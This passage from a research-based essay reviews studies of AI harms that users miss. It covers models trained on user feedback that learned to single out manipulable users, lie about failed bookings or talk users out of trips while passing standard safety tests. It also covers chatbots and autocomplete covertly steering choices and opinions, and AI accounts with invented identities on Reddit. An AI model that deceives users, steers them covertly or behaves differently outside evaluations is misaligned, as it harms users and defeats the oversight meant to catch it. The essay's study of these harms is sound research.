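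before: 0.98 × 70% + 0.02 × 50% = 69.6%

after: 0.98 × 70% + 0.02 × 90% = 70.4%

The company would see satisfaction rise by less than one percentage point and might well be pleased. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxic language did not reveal the change either. With 2% of users manipulable, the trained therapy model scored the same as the original on these tests, which did not contain the clues that set off its bad behaviour.

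Williams and Carroll tried two remedies, with mixed results. They first added ordinary safety examples to the training data, up to three quarters of the total. This did little to stop the harmful therapy advice but improved the model's scores on the standard tests, so it looked safer than it was. They also had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but the booking assistant, instead of lying, began to talk users out of the trip, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. A user who then decided not to go would probably not realise that the booking had failed.

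Later evidence partly supports this account. Meta's training on heart reactions and OpenAI's on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings both showed that feedback from real users can make a model favour pleasing them over other goals. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) found that a few malicious users could train a model to give everyone false information by rating its answers strategically, and that this took only a small amount of feedback. None of this establishes that a commercial chatbot has learned to single out vulnerable users. GPT-4o is weak evidence of such targeting because its flattery was so widespread.

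Looking for such targeting means comparing how a model treats different kinds of users, especially in the sorts of conversation it was trained on. Williams and Carroll point out that outsiders lack access to those conversations, so only the developer can check them. In their trial of this method, a language model reliably recognised the harmful therapy advice but often missed the subtler steering in the booking conversations.

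## Experiments on persuasion that its targets do not detect

Williams and Carroll used simulated users, so they could not ask them what they had noticed. Other researchers have tested chatbots and writing tools that steer real people in a chosen direction. They measured how much these systems influenced people and, separately, how many people realised they were being influenced.

### Choosing a book with a chatbot's help

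In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 Americans who read e-books to choose one book from a catalogue of 5,495. Participants expected to receive the book afterwards. The software randomly selected a fifth of the books each person saw and treated them as sponsored. A person unaffected by the promotion would therefore choose a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

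Participants shopped in one of five ways. One group used a search engine that placed sponsored books at the top of each page. A second used a chatbot that showed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally. The other three groups used a chatbot instructed to persuade them to pick a sponsored book. In one of these groups, the chatbot had no other instructions. In another, participants got a warning in advance and saw a "Sponsored" label beside each promoted book. In the last, the chatbot was also instructed to hide what it was doing.

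| | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score | Change in keeping the book after the truth came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
| Neutral chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Persuading chatbot | 61.2% | 17.9% | −5.2 points |
| Persuading chatbot with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
| Persuading chatbot that hid its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

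Switching from a search engine to a chatbot did not by itself significantly change how often people chose sponsored books. Instructing the chatbot to persuade people made them choose these books far more often, and this held for all five models tested, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The chatbot was less persuasive when it hid the intent to persuade, but people still chose sponsored books almost twice as often as they did with the search engine.

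The chatbots praised nearly every sponsored book, but they also talked down the alternatives, either by adding caveats or by describing them in a flat line that read like a genre label. Sponsored books did best in conversations where the chatbot talked down the alternatives more. The models chose their own tactics, so this is a correlation and may partly reflect which shoppers were easier to persuade. Talking down the alternatives would help explain why so few people noticed the promotion, since a dull description of a book does not look like advertising.

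### How many shoppers noticed

After shopping, participants said whether they had perceived any bias or promotional steering. Those who said yes then named the books they thought the system had favoured. Each person's detection score was the share of their named books that were sponsored, so someone who named two books and was right about one scored 50%. Anyone who reported no bias scored zero. The table shows the average score for each group.

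A low average could mean that people noticed nothing or that they suspected the wrong books. With the persuading chatbot, it was mostly the former:

22.3% reported bias × 80.1% of the books they named were sponsored = 17.9%

When the chatbot hid its intent, 14.6% of participants reported bias, and 68% of the books they named were sponsored. People who noticed the steering usually knew what they had been steered towards, so the weak step was P(notice), from the first section.

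Even these low figures may overstate how much shoppers noticed, because some people will report bias out of general suspicion. Searchers who reported bias were right about only 24.4% of the books they named, hardly better than guessing. Dividing the search group's score of 2.9% by 24.4% implies that about 12% of searchers reported bias. The 14.6% for the chatbot that hid its intent is not much higher.

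These numbers also set a minimum for how many people the chatbot influenced without their noticing. The persuading chatbot led 38.8 more people in every hundred to choose a sponsored book than the search engine did. Even if all 22.3 who reported bias were among them, at least 16.5 in every hundred changed their choice without noticing any bias. For the chatbot that hid its intent, the same subtraction gives only 3.7, which is too small to be strong evidence. The true number is probably higher in both cases, because some of those who reported bias would have resisted or were merely suspicious.

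None of this would have produced complaints, because all the chatbot groups, including those whose chatbot was working for a sponsor, rated their experience and satisfaction higher than the search group did. However, they were no more confident than the search group that the book suited them, and no more likely to expect to read it.

### What labels and the truth changed

Labels are the usual remedy for hidden advertising. In this experiment, the warning and labels lowered the share of people choosing a sponsored book by 5.7 percentage points, a difference that chance could easily explain. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 15.2 points to a rise of 3.8, so the experiment does not rule out a useful effect. The labelled version also ran a few weeks after the unlabelled one, which makes the comparison slightly less reliable.

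Surprisingly, the detection score reached only 35.1% among people shown a sponsorship label. Salvi and colleagues suggest that shoppers saw the label as a fact about the book and did not connect it with the chatbot's arguments. The wording of the question may also have contributed, since shoppers who have been told openly about sponsorship may not think of it as bias.

Participants could give up their book for a dollar. Between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book, with no significant differences between groups. The researchers then explained the experiment, revealed which books were sponsored and let people choose again. The share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points in the three persuasion groups, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it, and barely changed in the search group.

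This is close to the test discussed in the second section, in which users learn about an influence and can object to it. Most people kept the book they had chosen, but the alternative was a dollar rather than a different book, so someone who resented the steering but still preferred a free book to a dollar would have kept it. The drop is also hard to interpret as a reaction to persuasion alone, because it was 3.2 points even in the group whose chatbot had described every book neutrally. Learning that they had taken part in a study of manipulation may have been enough to put some people off.

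### Autocomplete that takes a side

Autocomplete, which suggests the next words as a person types, is less obviously a form of advice than a chatbot's book recommendation, because it seems only to save time. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others were given a writing assistant that had hidden instructions to argue for one side. The assistant was based on GPT-3, an early language model.

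Of the people whose assistant favoured social media, 45% later said that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. The shift was about 0.2 standard deviations in either direction. Laziness does not explain all of the effect on the posts, because people who spent four to six minutes writing still wrote posts that leaned the assistant's way.

Participants noticed the slant mainly when it went against their views. Of those who probably disagreed with the assistant, 30% said its suggestions were not balanced and reasonable, compared with 10% of those who probably agreed with it. A biased assistant would therefore get most of its complaints from people who disagree with it, while those whose existing views it was strengthening would mostly find it fair.

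*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same group, reports two experiments with 2,582 people. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes both in detail. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in education, and some received AI suggestions in favour of the tests. On a scale from 1 to 5, those who received suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the position the suggestions favoured than people who wrote alone.

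The shift also appeared among the roughly 30% of assisted writers who accepted none of the suggestions. These writers chose to reject the suggestions, so they may have differed from the comparison group to begin with, but the result suggests that ignoring autocomplete is not a reliable defence. Another group read the assistant's arguments as a list before writing, and their opinions moved less, so writing alongside the suggestions seems to have an effect beyond that of the arguments themselves. One theory is that people infer what they think from what they have just written.

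The second experiment recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking, so the researchers could compare each person's later views with their earlier ones. People who wrote with the assistant moved towards its side, while those who wrote alone did not.

Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that about three quarters of the assisted writers called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced". This is an imperfect measure of awareness, since a person can recognise that an argument is one-sided and still find it reasonable. But most participants also denied that the assistant had influenced their thinking.

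Some participants in the second experiment learned before writing that the assistant was biased, and others learned immediately afterwards, but neither group shifted any less. "Nothing helped," Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*. A general warning leaves writers to work out which suggestions are slanted and how much they have already been affected, which few people may be able to do.

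### Advisers with hidden aims

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an AI adviser could lead people to options that were clearly bad for them. The 233 participants were given hypothetical decisions about money or emotional problems. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones, such as buying a product that did not exist or responding to a conflict by blaming oneself. Participants rated the options, discussed them with the AI adviser and rated them again.

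One agent tried to help, a second had a hidden aim of promoting a harmful option, and a third had the same kind of aim plus a list of psychological tactics. In the emotional decisions, people moved to a harmful option in 42.3% of cases with the second agent and 41.5% with the third, compared with 12.8% with the helpful one. In the financial decisions, they did so in about 60% of cases with each manipulative agent. The paper gives two figures for the helpful agent in the financial decisions, 28.3% and 35.8%, both well below 60%.

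The list of tactics added little, so a company could build such an agent without expertise in psychology, just by giving an ordinary model a concealed goal.

Most participants who talked to the second agent considered it helpful. For financial decisions, 86.8% did, compared with 97.5% of those who talked to the agent that was actually helpful. For emotional decisions, the figures were almost equal, at 86.4% and 87.1%. Only 13.2% of participants mentioned signs of an ulterior motive in the second agent's financial advice, and 8.1% in its emotional advice. Sabour and colleagues did not ask about motives directly, so others may have had suspicions that they didn't write down. Real feedback forms have the same limitation, because they rarely ask users whether they think the product is working against them.

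### The undisclosed experiment on Reddit

These participants had all agreed to take part in a study. In a field experiment that became public in April 2025, University of Zurich researchers tested AI persuasion on people who had not agreed. The researchers used r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Over several months, their accounts posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments in the forum, which had 3.8 million members, according to The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent*. Some accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025).

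The forum's rules banned AI-written comments. Neither its moderators nor Reddit knew about the experiment in advance, and the moderators told members only after it ended. Reddit removed 21 of the 34 accounts that the researchers eventually disclosed, although Pursuit's *We can't tell if we're being persuaded* notes some confusion about the order of events. If the removals came before the disclosure, Reddit's own checks caught many of the accounts even though no member's complaint had exposed the experiment.

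The researchers said that telling people about the AI would have made the study unfeasible, and that they had checked every comment for harm. In *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), their summary of the work, they said they did the study because they were concerned that malicious actors could use such models to manipulate public opinion. The university defended the study, saying its insights were important and its risks minimal.

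Casey Fiesler, an information scientist, called the Reddit experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen." Critics objected that the forum's members had not consented and that the deception could make them stop trusting one another, which would ruin a forum built on honest argument. According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the university's ethics committee had warned that the study would be "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, but its advice was not binding. The researchers did not follow the recommendations, and the principal investigator later received a formal warning.

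Members of this forum had asked people to try to change their minds, so they knew others were trying to persuade them. They did not know who was doing it, or that the life stories were invented. Readers treat a commenter's claim to have survived a sexual assault as evidence, and here the claim was false. The false biographies seem to me the strongest objection to the experiment, because the researchers could have tested AI arguments without them.

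The researchers decided not to publish their results, so the case is poor evidence of how persuasive the comments were. It does show that AI accounts with made-up identities could take part in a closely moderated forum for months. The moderators contrasted the experiment with work by OpenAI, which had measured its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions. Salvi and colleagues instead recruited only people who had agreed in general to studies involving deception, and told them the truth at the end.

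### From these experiments to real products

In the shopping, autocomplete and adviser experiments, the researchers told the models which way to steer participants, so the results show what current models can do when instructed, not what commercial chatbots are doing. Without instructions to persuade, the shopping chatbots described sponsored and other books in much the same way. Jakesch and colleagues point out that a model can also be slanted by accident, but they deliberately tested a strong slant, and an accidental one would often be weaker.

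Companies have a motive to instruct chatbots to promote sponsors, because language models are expensive to run. Several large firms are already experimenting with sponsored content in AI products, according to Salvi and colleagues. The risk measured in their study arises when the model that answers the question also argues for the sponsor. An advertisement in a separate box beside the conversation would be closer to the study's search condition than to its persuading chatbot.

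Low stakes probably made people easier to influence. In a pilot of the book experiment, almost everyone who was offered $2 instead of the book took the money, although the average book in the catalogue cost $7.40. People who care that little about a book have little reason to resist a suggestion. Someone buying a car would probably compare prices elsewhere, and someone with a lifelong opinion on the death penalty may not shift by half a point. But people make many small choices with a chatbot's help, and a company can profit from steering these even if it cannot influence large ones.

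The exposure was also short. The book study took about 11 minutes, and the autocomplete studies measured opinions soon after the writing task, so they do not show whether the shift lasted a week. Regular users might come to trust a chatbot more, or they might notice the pattern and grow sceptical. The book experiment may understate the danger because it promoted books at random, while a real advertiser could promote books that each reader was already inclined to buy.

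Detection could also differ outside the laboratory. Participants who signed up for studies involving deception had more reason to be suspicious than a customer does, and they still noticed little. But they were doing a short paid task and may not have been very attentive.

### Tools that flag manipulation as it happens

If general warnings fail because they do not identify the manipulative sentence, a tool that points to it might work better. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, built an interface that tags suspicious messages during a conversation. Users can open a tag to see the relevant words highlighted, the tactic named and the hidden aim it may serve. An earlier version kept a list of everything detected so far on screen, but testers rarely used it and found it overwhelming.

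In the main experiment, 488 people asked for advice from an AI agent with a harmful hidden objective. Those who had the interface shifted their beliefs towards that objective 78% less than those who did not, and they considered the agent less ethical and its advice more biased.

This result is much better than those for the labels and autocomplete warnings. However, every participant talked to a manipulative agent, so the experiment cannot show whether the interface would also make people distrust an honest one. A tool that told users to ignore everything the chatbot wrote might have scored just as well.

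*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) tested a cartoon dog that sits beside the chat and barks when a separate model detects manipulation. The 150 participants planned a trip to Paris and researched a work presentation with a chatbot that behaved manipulatively at ten preset points. At one point, it described a hotel warmly and a nearby rival in one plain sentence, although the favoured hotel cost more and had worse ratings.

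Participants followed 71.7% of the manipulative suggestions without the dog and 53.7% when it gave barks they could dismiss. When the dog demanded a written reply before they could continue, they followed 63.0%, which was not significantly different from the rate without the dog. Briefing people on manipulative tactics before the conversation also did not significantly reduce the rate, much like the early warnings about autocomplete. With only about 30 people in each group, the experiment could have missed moderate effects.

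Throughout both tasks, participants could flag any message they thought was manipulative, much as they would with a report button, but 80% never flagged a manipulative one. The dog changed what people did, but it did not make them significantly more likely to flag anything or to say afterwards that they had been aware of manipulation. Flattery was especially hard to catch this way. Participants flagged 4% of the flattering messages and followed the suggestions in 77% of them.

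A company that offered such a tool could therefore protect some users and still receive almost no reports from them. The company would learn more from the tool's record of detections, provided the detector was accurate.

### Finding influence without asking its targets

Salvi and colleagues did not need anyone to notice the steering in order to measure it. They compared how often people chose books that chance had marked for promotion with how often they would have chosen them otherwise:

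influence = share choosing a product when promoted − share choosing it when not promoted

A company could do the same with its own sales records by promoting randomly selected products but not similar ones. It could also randomly give some users a version of its chatbot with no commercial instructions and compare what the two groups buy. Researchers can detect changes of opinion that participants don't notice by asking them what they think some weeks beforehand, as in the second autocomplete experiment.

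As in any randomised trial, the result is only an average. About 61 of every hundred people who used the persuading chatbot chose a sponsored book. Some 20 of them would have done so anyway, but the totals do not identify them.

Auditors can also detect a slant by examining a large sample of what a model writes. Jakesch and colleagues gave raters a sample of the assistant's full-sentence suggestions, and the raters judged that 86% supported the intended side. Most users, who each saw only a few suggestions, had found them balanced.

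Salvi and colleagues had three language models check the chatbots' book descriptions for 11 persuasive tactics, and counted a tactic only if all three found it. The models' verdicts closely matched those of human raters. Length was also a sign of persuasion. On average, the persuading chatbot wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book than about the others, and 29 more when it was hiding its intent.

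This comparison worked because the researchers knew which books were sponsored and had chosen them at random. An outside auditor who finds that a chatbot writes more about one brand of running shoe cannot tell from this alone whether the brand paid for it or makes better shoes. To find out, the auditor would need the chatbot company's list of sponsors and its instructions to the model, or a way to change the sponsor and see whether the advice changes.

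## Tests that reveal unnoticed errors and later loss of skill

In the book experiment, the researchers could measure hidden steering because they had chosen which books to promote. Chatbots also mislead people by accident, with no sponsor to look for. Researchers can still detect the harm by comparing people's performance with an objective standard, such as the correct answer, the measured time a task takes, or the score on an exam taken without help.

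### Wrong answers that people accept

People mostly ask chatbots about things they do not know, so they are poorly equipped to spot a wrong answer. Someone who asks whether two medicines are safe to take together would need to know the answer already to notice a mistake. Later events often fail to reveal the mistake too, as Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Bad financial or dietary advice may take years to cause noticeable harm, and a job application can be rejected for many reasons. Some questions, such as who was right in a family quarrel, never get a definite answer.

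Jones and colleagues tested how much this lack of feedback matters. In one experiment, about 200 psychology students answered questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a chatbot. The researchers told the chatbot which answer to argue for. On the first four questions, it argued for the right answer every time with some students and for the wrong answer every time with others. Only some students were told the correct answer after each conversation.

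The fifth question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, which averaged 95%. The chatbot always argued against them. The table shows how many gave up their correct answer.

| Chatbot's record on the first four questions | Students who received feedback | Students who received none |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

Without feedback, a chatbot that had been wrong four times out of four was about as persuasive as one that had been right every time. The gap between 48% and 38% could easily be due to chance. In an earlier experiment, also without feedback, students were unsure of their own answer to the last question, and both chatbots changed the minds of about 90% of them. Those students had some sense that the bad chatbot was less accurate. On a seven-point scale of how often the chatbot was wrong, they gave the bad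 one 4.0 and the good one 3.0, but they also gave 4.0 to a chatbot that had been wrong only half the time.

Feedback protected students from the bad chatbot, but two thirds of those who had seen the good one perform well then followed it into a mistake. This matters for how companies read complaints, because a more accurate chatbot may earn more trust for the errors it still makes:

accepted errors = answers × share wrong × share of wrong answers that users accept

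Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them are wrong, and users accept 40% of the wrong ones. They accept 40 errors and notice 60. The company then halves the number of errors to 50 per 1,000 answers, but users now trust the chatbot more and accept 70% of the wrong ones. They accept 35 errors and notice 15. Complaints would probably fall by about three quarters, while the number of errors that users accept would fall by only an eighth.

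Wrong answers from AI can also make people more confident. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people answered questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The researchers chose questions that the AI model almost always got wrong. Participants could always decline to answer.

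With no money at stake, people without AI answered 27.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 9.2% for people who had access to its advice. In the experiment that measured confidence, the average was 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it. Depending on the experiment, people without AI declined to answer 17% to 44% of the time, compared with 1% to 6% for people with AI. Some people with AI must have abandoned answers they would otherwise have got right. Paying ten cents for each correct answer and deducting ten for each wrong one made people consult the AI less often and get more answers right, but they still did worse than people without it.

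Both teams designed their tests so that the AI would give wrong answers, so their results show how people treat those answers, not how often chatbots give them. Marcoccia and colleagues found that stronger models, including GPT-5.5, often answered the film questions correctly, though all three models they checked failed the hardest question.

Inability to check an AI's answers only partly explains why users miss its errors. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 1,372 people short puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer but can be solved with some thought. Their AI assistant randomly gave the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others. People accepted the faulty reasoning 73.2% of the time and overruled it 19.7% of the time, according to Orland's *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*. Many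 of those who accepted it could have found the error by working through the puzzle themselves.

### Programmers who felt faster

People can misjudge how AI affects their work, even when they know that work very well. Dubach (2026) describes a 2025 trial by METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems. Sixteen experienced programmers worked through 246 tasks on open-source projects, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, but the programmers believed that AI had made them 20% faster.

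Each programmer did a given task only once, so nobody could directly compare the times with and without AI. The time that AI saves may also be easier to notice than the time it adds, because code that appears in seconds is impressive, while checking and repairing it feels like ordinary work. Whatever the cause, programmers who think AI made them 20% faster have no reason to report a 19% slowdown. The true slowdown could have been anywhere from 2% to 39%, a range that excludes the speed-up the programmers believed in.

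This result applies to the tools of early 2025, and METR no longer thinks it holds for newer ones. METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with more programmers and more recent tools (METR, 2026). Dubach reports that programmers from the first trial now finished tasks an estimated 18% faster with AI, and new recruits 4% faster. The uncertainty range for each estimate extends to a 9% slowdown.

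The true speed-up was probably larger, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join, and between 30% and 50% of participants kept some tasks out of the experiment. Programmers are most likely to withhold the tasks on which they expect AI to save the most time, so the trial loses the cases in which AI helps most. Some participants also ran several AI agents at once, which makes the time spent on any one task hard to interpret. METR considers a speed-up likely but calls its data "only very weak evidence" of the size, as quoted in Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*.

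Programmers seem to have some idea of where AI helps, even if they misjudge how much. TFD (2026) reanalysed the second set of data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and estimated a 6% speed-up overall, but 12% on tasks that programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially. When METR surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, the median answer was that AI tripled their speed. Nobody can confirm such a figure without measuring work done without AI, and fewer people are willing to work that way.

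### Why late harms are hard to trace

Timing a task can reveal a harm that occurs during it. A delayed-onset harm is hard to link to its cause because it appears long after the use that caused it. For example, DES, a drug taken by pregnant women, caused cancer in some of their daughters years later.

Suppose a translator relies on a chatbot for three years and then struggles to find words in front of a client. She could attribute this to other causes, such as a new job or poor sleep. Even if she suspects the chatbot, it has gone through many versions, so she cannot go back and test the one she started with. She also noticed the benefit immediately, each time a translation took ten minutes instead of an hour, so she thinks of the chatbot as helpful. Any ratings she gave along the way would reflect this benefit but not the later loss of skill.

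Researchers can avoid some of this wait by taking the tool away and testing people without it.

### Students who practised with AI

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) compared three groups of high school students practising mathematics. One group used GPT Base, which worked much like an ordinary chatbot. Another used GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model, GPT-4, but had limits and guidance designed with teachers. The third had no AI. All three groups then took an exam without AI.

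| | Practice score, compared with no AI | Exam score, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | No clear decline |

The practice figures come from a summary on the website Live in the Future. The percentages are relative, so if students without AI averaged 60 out of 100 on the exam, a 17% reduction would mean an average of about 50.

The GPT Base students seem to have used the chatbot to get through the problems without learning the mathematics. They copied answers much more often than the GPT Tutor students, whose version took them through the reasoning step by step. The harm therefore depended on the product's design, since both groups had access to AI but only the GPT Base students clearly did worse in the exam because of it.

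A company that measured how well students solved problems while using its product would have seen large gains from both versions. Even for GPT Tutor, practice scores were a poor guide to learning, since they more than doubled without a matching rise in exam scores. The exam revealed the difference because students took it without the tool and could be compared with classmates who had never had it. A student who did badly could easily have blamed the difficulty of the exam.

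The trial is good evidence that practising with an unrestricted chatbot can reduce what students learn. It is weaker evidence about how long the gap lasts, or about adults who learned a skill before they had AI and then stopped practising that skill.

### Endoscopists who had used AI

The best-known evidence on such adults comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. Growths called adenomas can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which she finds at least one, and patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop cancer later. Some clinics use AI software that marks suspicious spots on the screen.

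Four Polish clinics introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021 and used it on some days but not others. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked at how well 19 doctors did without it. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

| | Detection rate without AI | Detection rate with AI |
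|---|---|---|
| Three months before the software arrived | 28.4% | — |
| Three months after | 22.4% | 25.3% |

The adenoma detection rate in examinations without AI fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If AI caused the fall, about 60 fewer of every 1,000 patients examined without it learned that they had an adenoma. But the number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed, so the doctors may mainly have missed less dangerous ones.

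A patient with a missed adenoma cannot complain about it, because she goes home with good news. If she develops cancer years later, she has no reason to suspect software that was switched off during her examination. Her doctor does not know about the missed adenoma either. According to Fortune (2025), Romańczyk, who works at one of the clinics, found the results surprising. The results came to light because the clinics had recorded what doctors found in each examination.

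The table also shows how a trial could mislead. The doctors' detection rate was 28.4% before they ever used AI. After the software arrived, it was 22.4% without AI and 25.3% with it, so a trial covering only those later months would make AI appear to improve detection. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier randomised trials may have overstated the benefits of AI because using it had already made the doctors in the comparison group worse.

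### Other explanations for the fall

The Polish study had no comparison clinics that went without AI during the same months, so another change could have caused the fall. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, and the clinics gave the freed appointments to patients on their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. Busier doctors may look less carefully, and the researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent looking.

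Patients in the second period were also slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. Adjusting for age and sex did not remove the fall. Rates fell at all four clinics, though by very different amounts. The two clinics with the highest initial rates had the largest falls, as would happen if those initial rates had been high by chance. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible. Replying to letters about the study, Budzyń and his co-authors described their work as "hypothesis-generating".

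*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a larger Norwegian study, did not find the same effect. The study followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
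|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. This is reassuring, but it does not rule out a loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. Some of the less experienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase, and that whole group had gained practice by then, which could have hidden a loss.

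Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both results could be right. Their doctors had stopped using AI by the last phase, while the Polish doctors were still using it on some days and not others. The loss may be a temporary habit of waiting for the software to point things out. A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues fits this explanation less well. Its clinic had AI in half the examination rooms, so doctors kept using it, yet their detection without AI did not decline. Pedersen and colleagues note that three years of practice could have offset some loss there too.

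The evidence that AI causes experienced doctors to lose skill is therefore weak. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, classes the Polish result as a signal that needs testing. A randomised trial could settle the question by giving AI to some clinics and not others, then testing all their doctors without it. Most other professions lack the data even for a study like the Polish one, because nobody routinely records how well lawyers draft or translators find words without help.

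### When losing a skill does no harm

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, argue that even a proven loss of skill among the Polish doctors might not matter. When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and can give more attention to the rest. For example, an endoscopist who leaves some of the scanning to software might inspect hidden parts of the bowel more thoroughly. Van de Sande and colleagues think this shift becomes unsafe only when hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need if the software is absent, working badly or misleading.

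The argument holds only if a person using the tool does at least as well as they did alone before. There is good evidence of this in some settings. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) describes a study of over 334,000 colonoscopies in American veterans' hospitals, which found that AI raised detection whatever the doctor's skill. In a Swedish trial that Sánchez describes, AI support raised the number of breast cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women. But the Polish doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, no better than their earlier rate without it.

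The tool also has to be available when the person needs it. The Polish doctors lacked it on some days because of the study design, and a hospital that never switches its software off would face less risk from lost skill. Mathematics students do not have it in the exam. Chatbot users depend on companies that can change or withdraw a model at short notice, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. A rival product may replace most of what they lose, but they would still have no help during an outage or in a meeting where they have to argue for themselves.

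Having a tool always available does not make up for lost skill if the person can no longer catch the tool's mistakes. Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov, in the same exchange of letters, worry that endoscopists may start looking for the software's markings instead of for polyps, and so miss whatever the software misses. Sánchez found studies in which doctors' accuracy dropped sharply when the AI's suggestions were wrong. People who never had the skill are even less able to catch mistakes. Hamsa Bastani told Knowledge at Wharton that students who use AI as a crutch may not build the basic skills they need to use it well. The comparison with calculators is weakest here, because calculators rarely make arithmetic errors.

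Users' reliance on a chatbot is poor evidence that it is reliable enough for losing the skill not to matter, though they may sincerely believe it is. Without feedback, the students tested by Jones and colleagues were about as willing to follow an adviser that had always been wrong as one that had always been right. Checking the belief requires measurement. Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to track doctors' performance with and without AI separately, and to schedule regular practice with the software switched off. A translator who works alone could translate a page unaided every few months and ask a colleague to compare it with her work from before she used a chatbot.

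## Conversation records and usage patterns as signs of unreported harm

The translator can compare two pages of her own work, but no similar test exists for advice about a marriage or for a friendship with a chatbot. In these cases, the conversation itself may be the best evidence of harm. Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old former health policy analyst, told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts that she kept from her parents, her best friend and her therapist, according to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026). Before her death, her parents had thought job hunting was causing her anxiety and poor sleep.

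Chatbot companies hold millions of conversations and logs of when and how long each person used the product. Once someone has decided what signs of harm to look for, software can search both for them, even if no user has complained.

### What counts as disempowerment

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. By their definition, a person is disempowered to the extent that:

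1. her beliefs about reality are inaccurate;
2. her value judgments are not true to her own values;
3. her actions do not fit her values.

Their example is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. A chatbot could convince her that the land is scrub when it is home to endangered species. It could pressure her into ranking the local economy above the forest, even though she cares more about the forest. Or she could have it write her public comment because she is short of time, and the comment could fail to express her view.

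The definition leaves out many changes that other people might regret. Someone who buys a satellite navigation device and forgets how to steer by the stars is not disempowered, and neither is someone who chooses to defer to an expert. Ruth, who sees her friends less and prefers it that way, might not be disempowered either.

A transcript rarely shows what a person's values are, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation leads to one of these three outcomes. They compare it to the risk faced by a patient whose doctor controls both the prescriptions and much of what the patient understands about the illness. The doctor's control creates a risk even if the doctor never abuses it.

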